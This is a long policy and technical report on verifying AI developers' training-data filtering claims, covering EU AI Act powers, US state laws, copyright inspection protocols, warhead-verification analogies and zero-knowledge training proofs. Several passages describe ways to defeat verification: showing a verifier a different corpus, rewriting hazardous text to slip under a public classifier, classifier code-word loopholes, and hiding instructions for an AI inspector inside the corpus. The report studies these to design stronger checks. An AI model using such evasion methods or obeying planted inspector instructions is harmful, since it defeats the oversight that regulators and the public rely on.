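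Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the Act's enforcement. The Commission could use it to test a filtering claim without inspecting the corpus, by asking for the filter's code, the log of its decisions, the fingerprints of the corpus before and after filtering, and probably a proof. A developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, so even an answer without a proof is some evidence for the claim.

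It is less clear that the Commission could demand the corpus itself this way. The words "any additional information" don't exclude it, but a developer could object that a trillion tokens of text are far more than the Commission needs to assess compliance. No court has settled the point.

If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint outside experts to help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, specifies what access it may request, including source code, the model's weights, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August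 2026 as the date these rules took effect.

Training data isn't on the list. The list is open-ended, and some employees can presumably open the corpus, so the Commission could argue for including it. But the regulation grants access to "elements of the general-purpose AI model", and a developer could reply that its training text is not an element of the finished model.

Only the rules for high-risk systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, explicitly name training data. Article 74 of the Act gives the authorities that police these systems "full access" to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for their work. The Act is stricter about source code, which the authorities can get only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

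Amendments in July 2026 gave the AI Office the same power over many systems whose developer also made the underlying model (Article 75). Under Article 75a, its officials can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and order the company to keep records.

If a developer sells a recruitment tool built on its own language model, the AI Office could demand the data used to develop the tool, and might argue that this includes the model's whole training corpus. It would still have to explain why it needed the corpus to assess a recruitment tool. An investigation of bias against women could plausibly justify the demand, but a check for virology papers would be much less plausible as a reason. The right to enter premises also applies only within the EU, and many developers keep their data elsewhere.

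### What secrecy the authorities owe

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary". They must secure it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed agreements guaranteeing adequate secrecy.

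The July regulation binds outside experts to the same duties. The Commission must check experts' information security before appointing them and can dismiss any who fail to protect secrets. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) read these rules as deliberately designed to give sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies' trade-secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce, even though Article 78 protects legitimate secrets.

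A developer that offered a zero-knowledge proof of its filter might argue that, under the "strictly necessary" test, the Commission no longer needed to see the corpus. The Commission could answer that the proof doesn't show whether the filter catches the right documents, and that an inspector might notice problems that nobody had thought to check for. If a court sided with the developer, better proofs would reduce the regulator's access to the corpus.

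### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes sanctions that include restricting a model's availability and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators.

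The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Euractiv had previously reported that many developers had published thin training-data summaries or none. Virkkunen described questions about procedures and missing paperwork, and did not mention any demand to read a corpus. The Commission is probably not close to re-running filters, since it is still trying to get summaries from developers.

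### What US laws require

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources and size, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them. The law doesn't appoint an auditor. Mondaq notes that it doesn't require developers to disclose the full contents of their datasets, and that it has no penalties of its own, so the state has to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

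LawAI points out that California's AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued the state over the law on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law violated the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague. xAI also asked for a temporary block, saying the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

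In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data transparency law. Tech Newsday, in *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, reports that Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with those of its competitors.

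xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The company argued in writing that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI had not named a single secret it would have to publish. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief in favour of more transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

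Some critics think the summaries reveal too little. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, complains that OpenAI's disclosure lists broad categories, such as public internet sources and licensed datasets, so copyright holders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. Orr also argues that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer chose them.

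A confidential inspection would address much of xAI's complaint, since its rivals would learn nothing. But it would do little for the consumers AB 2013 is meant to inform unless they trusted the inspector's conclusion.

Illinois has gone further on auditing with SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes rules for accessing, keeping and publishing audit results but mentions no right for auditors to read training data. But SB 315 also requires developers to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks. If the plan relied on filtering, an auditor would have good reason to ask for evidence that the filter ran.

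Two California laws deal with auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditing organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law gives anyone access to a developer's data, though the standards under SB 813 could eventually specify what auditors need to see.

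The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal described in Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator who works in the building could re-run a filter more easily than a visitor, but would still need permission to open the corpus.

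| Measure | Who gets access, and to what | Does it reach the corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | The public gets a summary, and authorities get a description of the filter | No |
| EU, Article 91 | The Commission gets any information it needs to assess compliance | Possibly, but untested |
| EU, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts get the model, its code and its weights | Not named, and untested |
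| EU, Articles 74 and 75a | Authorities get the data behind high-risk systems | Yes, but only for high-risk systems |
| California, AB 2013 | The public gets a summary | No |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody yet; the laws set up standards and a register for auditors | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors check the developer once a year | No right mentioned by the Transparency Coalition |
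| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies | Depends on the powers they receive |

### How lawyers inspected OpenAI's training data

Copyright lawsuits have gone further than any of these laws. In September 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of the authors Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay inspect its training data. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never shown this data to an outside party before. The authors accused OpenAI of training on hundreds of thousands of books from websites that share pirated copies.

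Under the agreement, the inspection would take place in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet or network connection. Visitors would have to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). They could take notes by hand or on a separate computer, but could not copy any training data into their notes.

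TechStory adds that the visitors could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers. OpenAI's representatives would supervise the transfer of notes to another device at the end of each day. Law360 reported in *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) that a magistrate judge adopted the protocol.

A court set similar rules for Microsoft, which The New York Times and other newspapers had sued along with OpenAI. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) requires Microsoft to provide the data as the company normally keeps it, on a secured laptop with adequate tools for viewing and searching it.

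The authors' lawyers soon wanted more than a supervised look and asked for a complete copy of a dataset called English Colang. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) recounts that OpenAI defended a "20,000-word solution" as a reasonable compromise and warned that a full copy would be stored on a less secure system. In the running example, 20,000 words would be fewer than 30 average documents. The court ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset but let it keep the size and technical details out of the public record. It also told both sides to write a new security protocol under seal.

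In 2024, The New York Times told the court that its lawyers had spent more than 150 hours gathering possible evidence, which OpenAI then erased by mistake. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or the file names. According to Notebookcheck, the newspaper said that it could not use the recovered files to show where its articles had gone in the training datasets. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this account.

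In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the court about whether it could search its training data. The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff, reported the publishers' claim that a largely redacted deposition showed OpenAI could have provided data they had sought for years. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for several of the newspapers, accused the company of two years of misrepresentations. These are one side's allegations in a continuing case.

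Both disputes suggest that a visitor who depends on the developer's machines and staff can be misled or lose work without any breach of secrecy. A commitment would partly help an auditor, because if OpenAI had handed over a fingerprint of its files and folders beforehand, anyone could have detected a later change. But a fingerprint can't restore deleted data, so the auditor would also need a backup that the developer could not alter.

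Inspection in a locked room would suit a filter audit better than it suits a copyright case. Copyright lawyers look for particular works and want to take copies to court, which the rules on notes prevent. An auditor who re-runs a filter can leave with a few lines of results, such as whether the two fingerprints matched and how many decisions differed.

The auditor would need much more computing power than a laptop. The classifier stage in the running example takes an H100 about 56 hours under good conditions. The two sides would also have to agree on who controls the machine. OpenAI's protocol kept the data on a computer at its own office, but an auditor would want a machine that the developer could not have tampered with. The auditor could bring a machine, keep it off every network, and let the developer destroy its drives afterwards.

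### Leaks, theft and changes of employer

Visitors to OpenAI's inspection room could not copy four terabytes of text into their notes, but they could easily remember the name of a dataset. If xAI is right that a partial list of sources would help its rivals, the most valuable secrets may be short enough to memorise. The disputes over OpenAI's data have mostly concerned evidence that the company allegedly lost or withheld, rather than leaks by visiting lawyers. That is only mildly reassuring, because a leak from memory might never be discovered.

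Developers already run the risk that their own staff will leak details of training data. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI told the court that details of its datasets are "highly valuable — and kept secret", and that its safeguards include documents that employees sign. An audit would give a few more people access, and they would learn less than those employees already know.

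Theft is a greater risk when the data leaves the developer's premises. If a regulator kept copies of five developers' corpora, a thief could steal them all from one place. Article 78 requires authorities to secure such data and delete it promptly, but a legal duty cannot guarantee that their security will hold. An auditor can avoid most of this risk by re-running the filter on site and taking away only the result.

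The Commission can require a developer to turn off any logging that would record how the Commission's evaluators use the model. This stops the developer from learning what they are testing and preparing for it. It also makes leaks harder to trace, because it removes records that could later show which evaluator had opened a particular file.

People who have seen one developer's secrets may also go to work for another. The July regulation deals with this only when the Commission plans to fine a developer and the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the Commission's unredacted files, which may contain other companies' secrets. If one of them takes a job with that developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, both the expert and the developer must tell the Commission. The expert must also give an assurance that they no longer have the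 documents and will keep their contents secret.

The regulation does not forbid them to take the job. It has no comparable notification rule for the experts the Commission appoints. Before choosing these experts, the Commission looks at any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months, and they must stay independent while they serve. They also owe a duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties. That duty can deter someone from handing over a file, but it can do little to stop an engineer who has seen which data mixture worked well from using that knowledge to avoid testing the others.

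### Personal data

A corpus scraped from the web contains names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and some developers also train on their users' conversations. If auditors get access, more people may read this material.

Legal scrutiny can also cause personal data to be kept for longer. In the New York Times case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve records of ChatGPT's output that it would otherwise have deleted. The news publishers and OpenAI agreed to end this continuing duty, with some conditions, in October 2025, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* at the US District Court for the Southern District of New York.

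For the same group of cases, the protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* has OpenAI draw two samples of five million rows of conversation data and make its best efforts to anonymise them before use.

Anonymising the corpus before a filter audit would stop it from matching the developer's commitment, because replacing even one name changes a document's hash. It might also change the classifier's score. The auditor therefore has to run the filter on the original text. People need to read only the documents for which the two runs give different results and any sample they draw to judge the filter's quality, and the developer can remove names from those copies.

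### The fear of copyright claims

Developers also worry that what they show an inspector will be used in a lawsuit. According to Orr, copyright litigation has already encouraged them to keep quiet about what their datasets contain and how they made them.

EU law gives developers some reassurance about confidentiality. Under Recital 108, the AI Office should check that a developer has a copyright policy and a public summary, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The Office may use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. People who read the Commission's files during a fining procedure may use them only in that procedure or in related cases under the Act. By contrast, the Commission designed the public summaries partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

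These limits bind the authorities and anyone they allow to see the files, but a publisher can still sue the developer and ask a court for the same data. In the US, lawyers can also demand documents from people who aren't parties to a lawsuit, so an auditor's notes might become evidence unless a law protected them.

An audit can also make a developer easier to sue. To show that its filter checked every document, a developer has to keep a fingerprint of each document and a record of each decision. A publisher could ask a court to make the developer search those records for the publisher's articles. The developer would struggle to argue that it cannot do this if it has already told a regulator that it searched a billion documents for 6,178 technical terms.

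The fear is therefore reasonable, though a legislature could reduce it by barring the use of audit records in copyright cases. Copyright holders would probably object to losing evidence that might prove their claims.

Replacing the inspection with a zero-knowledge proof would keep the documents out of the auditor's notes. But the developer would still need the corpus and the fingerprints to make the proof. A court could order the developer to hand them over, as one did with English Colang.

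## Verifiers who cannot be shown the data

A confidential inspection helps only people who trust the inspector. A government would be unlikely to rely on an auditor that a rival government had picked, and the rival would not let an outsider read its leading developer's corpus. Nor could every member of the public inspect the data under a non-disclosure agreement.

### What has to stay hidden, and from whom

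Two rival states might agree to keep dangerous biology out of the training data for their largest models. Each would want to check the other's developers without exposing its own developers' secrets. The weights need the most protection, because anyone who copies them has the model. The training documents also need protection, because the choice and mixture of text affect how good a model is. The architecture, which is the number and arrangement of the network's layers, needs protection too. The states could write the filtering classifier together, so neither would need to hide it from the other. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide everything else, but so could a jointly guarded machine that displays only "pass" or "fail".

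Anything a developer shows the public also reaches its rivals, copyright lawyers and people who want to build weapons. The documents, the weights, the architecture and perhaps the classifier therefore have to stay hidden permanently. Most people would probably accept a signed report from an auditor they trust. People who trust no auditor need a proof to check the filtering claim themselves. That proof should be zero-knowledge, because an ordinary proof might leak some information, even if only a little, and attackers could study it indefinitely.

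A customer, such as a hospital that buys access to a model, can write the filtering claim into its contract and accept an auditor's certificate as evidence. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, it already has the weights and the architecture, so only the documents and the classifier need to be kept secret from it. A competitor should learn nothing beyond the result, because it could use even a small leak about the data mixture. But competitors that had all promised to filter could jointly hire an auditor, and would need zero knowledge only if they could not agree on an auditor.

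Sometimes the data is dangerous to share with anyone. A filter collects the most hazardous documents in a corpus, and even if each was already on the web, having them together saves someone building a weapon from searching for them. The developer can usually withhold these documents, because a verifier only needs to run the filter on the retained corpus to check that nothing hazardous remains. The verifier needs the removed documents only to check that the developer did not remove too much.

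The removed documents can still leak indirectly, through unsalted hashes of them or through the classifier, which someone could run over the web to build a similar collection. The classifier may therefore need to stay secret for safety as well as commercial reasons.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Arms control has a similar problem, because inspecting a warhead could reveal its design. Partly for this reason, past treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers rather than warheads (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

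*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without measuring its design. The paper explains the idea with marbles. A prover has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to show this without revealing the number. She privately fills ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. The verifier picks nine pairs and checks that their buckets match. The prover then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.

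If both buckets now hold 731,204 marbles, the bags held the same number, but the verifier cannot tell whether each bag held 40 or 400. If the bags held 40 and 60, the prover could hide the difference by putting 20 extra marbles in one bucket of a single pair. This works only if the verifier happens to leave that pair unopened, a one in ten chance.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, showed in simulations that such a method could detect missing material while revealing nothing about the design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then tried it with a neutron beam and seven detectors in which neutrons produce countable bubbles. With no object in the way, each detector would collect about 1,190 bubbles. If a genuine warhead let through enough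 neutrons to produce 700 bubbles at one position, the host would secretly preload that detector with 490. A matching warhead would bring the total to 1,190, so the inspector would see only the count from an unobstructed beam, plus random noise.

A host with a fake warhead could preload detectors to match the fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead she trusts, for instance because she picked it from a deployed missile. If she puts the fake's detectors behind the reference warhead, the totals will be wrong. In slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

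Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. An identical arrangement gave flat totals. Swapping the cubes from left to right, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced clear differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, and the team suggested repeating the test in such cases. The objects stay secret only if the host follows the rules, because a mismatch can reveal something about them. The team regards this risk of disclosure as a possible deterrent to cheating.

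Later experiments place a secret filter in the beam. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors can then infer at most the combined mass and composition of the warhead and filter. This gives them only an upper limit for the warhead, and one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter make that limit too high to be useful.

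Kowitt and colleagues combined a secret uranium foil with a measuring circuit of about 500 simple parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 parts handle the raw signal, and the inspector sees only the neutron counts from two agreed time windows. The system distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. However, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says that an optimal protocol is still not fully worked out, despite decades of research.

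### Where the comparison with data fails

Each of these warhead tests compares an object with a trusted reference. Nobody has a reference copy of a properly filtered corpus, and a new corpus should differ from every earlier one. Checking a filtering claim is closer to what arms-control experts call the attribute approach, which tests for agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues warn that once the two sides agree on thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed.

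A neutron beam also passes through the warhead itself, while a proof about a corpus starts from files that the developer supplies. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a system in which each state commits to its warhead records and uses zkSNARKs to prove that every change follows the treaty's rules. These proofs have the same limitation, since they depend on the accuracy of the national databases behind them. Perry and Zhukov argue that states keep those databases accurate because a false one could make them lose track of a real weapon. A developer, however, could keep a false corpus alongside the real one for little more than the price of the disks.

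This problem is worse for training data than for warheads because data can be copied, while a warhead on the test stand cannot be inside a missile at the same time. A developer can therefore show a verifier one corpus while training on another.

Perry and Zhukov's design hashes every record with both an American and a Russian hash function, so the commitments stay secure as long as either function is secure. Two states that distrusted each other's standards could commit to training corpora in the same way.

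According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this could change if AI's risks come to seem more pressing.

### A plan to prove how a model was trained

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a check that does not rely only on the developer's files. It adds devices that record the traffic between the computers training the model. The plan has four steps:

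1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights, a private description of the training procedure and any claims it wants to make about the run.
2. During training, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The auditor's devices separately hash the data that passes between servers.
3. The auditor commits to a random seed before training but reveals it only after both records are final. The seed determines which steps and values to check.
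4. The developer reruns the chosen steps and proves in zero knowledge that the values follow from the committed data and weights and match the recorded traffic.

One possible claim about data filtering is that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of the dataset. The developer can support this by proving the classifier's results on a random sample of documents without revealing the documents. Hoeffding's bound then gives a limit on the flagged share of the whole dataset. The sample can be small compared with the corpus, but the limit is coarse. By the earlier calculation, a sample of 2.6 million documents determines the share to within a tenth of a percentage point, and in a corpus of a billion documents that margin is a million documents.

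Challenging training steps helps answer the harder question of whether the developer trained on anything else. If a developer spreads a trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, each step uses 10 million, so 300 million undeclared tokens would fill 30 steps. Checking 1,000 steps at random would have about a 26% chance of catching at least one of the 30, and reaching 99% would take about 14,200 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the simplest checks cost up to $12 each in computing, so 14,200 would cost up to $170,000, plus the work of recreating those steps.

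The auditor's devices also reveal how many steps the computers took, so a developer can't leave extra steps out of its record. But they cover only the data centres where the auditor has installed them, so a developer could do further training somewhere else.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT hides the model's weights but makes its architecture public. The plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hides both, though the verifier still learns the length of the training run, the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

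### What exists so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their plan would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. The largest part is the slowdown from forcing the hardware to give identical results every time. They measured this on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, running on eight H100s. The slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192. The 0.5% to 1.5% they attribute to hashing is an estimate for software that still needs optimising.

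The slowdown could be larger in practice because the measurements leave out a common way of splitting each layer among several GPUs. Making that method repeatable with current software reduces the communication speed in its slowest part by 64% to 89%, and the team proposes to write replacement software.

Nobody has built the whole system. The team expects a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, if research groups make coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights, using the same rounded arithmetic as the GPUs. Nobody has shown this for a full language model, and the first target is a network with only a million parameters. The plan also leaves out three increasingly common approaches: reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models,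 which use only some of their weights for each token.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their figure with a training overhead of about 500,000 times, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues. At that rate, verifying a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion. But the two figures cover different amounts of checking. Under the team's assumptions about proving speed, proving every multiplication in one training step would cost about $3 billion, while proving a random sample from each matrix product would cost about $14,000. Sampling this way in all 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4 billion, so the team would prove only a sample of the steps, for a total of about $326,000.

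Nearly all the savings therefore come from checking less. That is reasonable against a developer that cheats on a large scale, since a sample of 1,000 steps would almost certainly expose cheating in 1% of all steps. But the same sample would have only a 1% chance of catching a single bad step.

The plan's secrecy also needs work. Its reference proof system is RISC Zero, a zkVM. After Haböck and Kindi found gaps in several provers, RISC Zero (2024) warned users that its system did not provably have zero knowledge, although it knew of no attack. The company has since fixed the gap. But its *Cryptographic Security Model*, an undated guide that may predate the fix, says that the zkVM aims for perfect zero knowledge and that the company has not written a mathematical proof that it succeeds. The guide recommends caution where privacy is critical.

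A developer hiding weights from a foreign government would therefore be wise to wrap the final proof in a second one. RISC Zero already offers such a wrapper, mainly to make proofs smaller, but someone with a future quantum computer could forge the outer proof. The plan could instead use a16z crypto's Jolt, a zkVM that now offers zero knowledge without wrapping, but someone would have to add circuits for the GPUs' rounded arithmetic.

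The auditor's device has to read the traffic between servers in order to hash it, and that traffic includes pieces of the model. Zero knowledge does not protect this traffic, so the developer must trust the device to release only hashes.

### Hiding the data without zero knowledge

If both sides have to trust a box on the network cables, they might prefer a larger box that does the whole check. For the filter in the running example, this could be one server with eight H100s, which could re-run the classifier in about seven hours under good conditions.

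Ordinary replay always leaves one side depending on the other's honesty, because whoever controls the server could cheat. If the developer controls it, the corpus stays safe, but the developer could doctor the machine to print a false result. The verifier can trust the result from a server it controls itself, but then the developer has to send the corpus to a machine that might copy it.

Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides physically secure. The two sides would agree on the program, load the corpus, seal the room and let out only the result. A single "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit. But a verifier that could keep asking whether particular pages were in the corpus would eventually learn a lot, so the sides should agree on the questions in advance. They should also fix when the machine outputs its result, because a doctored machine could leak information through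 the timing.

Both sides still have to trust the chips. Kowitt and colleagues used 500 large components because, they note, inspectors cannot rule out hidden functions in a digital chip with millions of tiny ones. A language-model classifier could not run on a circuit that simple. But the circuit that displays the result, where it is most important to prevent leaks, could be just as simple.

Secure enclaves replace the guards with features of the chip. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, and the verifier checks the signature. This could suit a customer that already trusts the chip's manufacturer, but it suits rival states much less, because the manufacturer, or a government putting pressure on it, might be able to forge signatures or read the data. Baker and colleagues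 say some versions of these features are already common but raise severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

| Method | What the verifier receives | Whom the verifier must trust | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the developer's machine | The result | The developer | Nobody new |
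| Replay on the verifier's machine | The corpus | Nobody new | The verifier |
| Jointly secured cluster | An agreed result | The chip makers and its own guards | The chip makers and its own guards |
| Secure enclave | A signed result | The chip maker | The chip maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof | The designers of the proof system and circuit | The designers of the proof system and the writers of the prover |

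A sealed machine could also run an AI inspector, which, unlike a proof, could look for hazards that nobody had written into the filter, as a human inspector might. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that such a system could read sensitive material and report only a conclusion that is safe to share. It estimates that this is one to four years away and notes that the models need to become harder to manipulate. A developer could, for instance, hide instructions to the inspector in one of the billion documents. Both sides would also have to trust the inspector model, and its report would have to be short, because a long one could leak the secrets.

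None of these methods alone shows that the developer trained on the corpus it supplied. A sealed cluster would also have to replay parts of the training run to show that.

### Should the classifier be public?

The filtering claim in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan depends on a public classifier. Publishing the classifier lets everyone judge whether it works but also helps people evade it. A dishonest developer could rewrite virology papers until they score just below the threshold, then prove truthfully that the classifier flags none of them. Outsiders who wanted models to learn the material could post similar text on the web. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that smuggling meaning past a data filter is harder to catch than breaking a limit on computing power.

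Keeping the classifier secret avoids this, but the verifier then learns very little. A classifier that scores every document at zero would pass the whole corpus, and a zero-knowledge proof that hid the classifier would still be valid.

One solution combines a confidential audit with a zero-knowledge proof. The developer shows the classifier to an auditor, who tests it on labelled documents and signs its hash. The developer then publishes a proof that the classifier with that hash flags nothing in the retained corpus. The auditor never needs to see the corpus. The public has to trust the auditor's opinion of the classifier, but not the developer's account of how it was used. The developer should hand over the hash before it learns which test documents the auditor will use, or it could train the classifier to do well on them.

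The developer could even keep the classifier secret from the auditor. It would commit to the classifier, then receive a fresh set of test documents and prove how the classifier scored them. A set of 10,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each would contain 10 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 100 billion the classifier reads in the running example. By the earlier estimate, the proof would cost less than $20. The auditor would learn how often the classifier was right on those documents, but could not examine the program for a deliberate loophole, such as a code word that makes any document score zero.

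Some judgments cannot be turned into a program, such as a biologist's judgment of whether an unusual paper is dangerous. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that checks relying on an outside judge cannot in general be zero-knowledge, even if the verifier can do unlimited work. The basic obstacle is that to confirm the biologist's opinion, the verifier has to ask about the paper, and so has to know what it says.

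The proposed remedy is for the biologist to read each paper and sign a statement that links its text to the verdict. The developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on a "harmless" verdict for every document in a random sample. The biologist still sees the papers, and everyone else has to trust the biologist to answer honestly and keep the signing key safe.

Rival states may have no auditor or biologist whom both trust. Instead, the developer can commit to its retained corpus before the other state reveals a classifier of its own, so that the developer cannot rewrite documents to fool it. The developer can then run the classifier and prove the result in zero knowledge, or both sides can run it in a sealed room, which also keeps the classifier secret from the developer. A developer that sees the classifier can prepare for it in the next training run, so the other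 state would need a new one each time.
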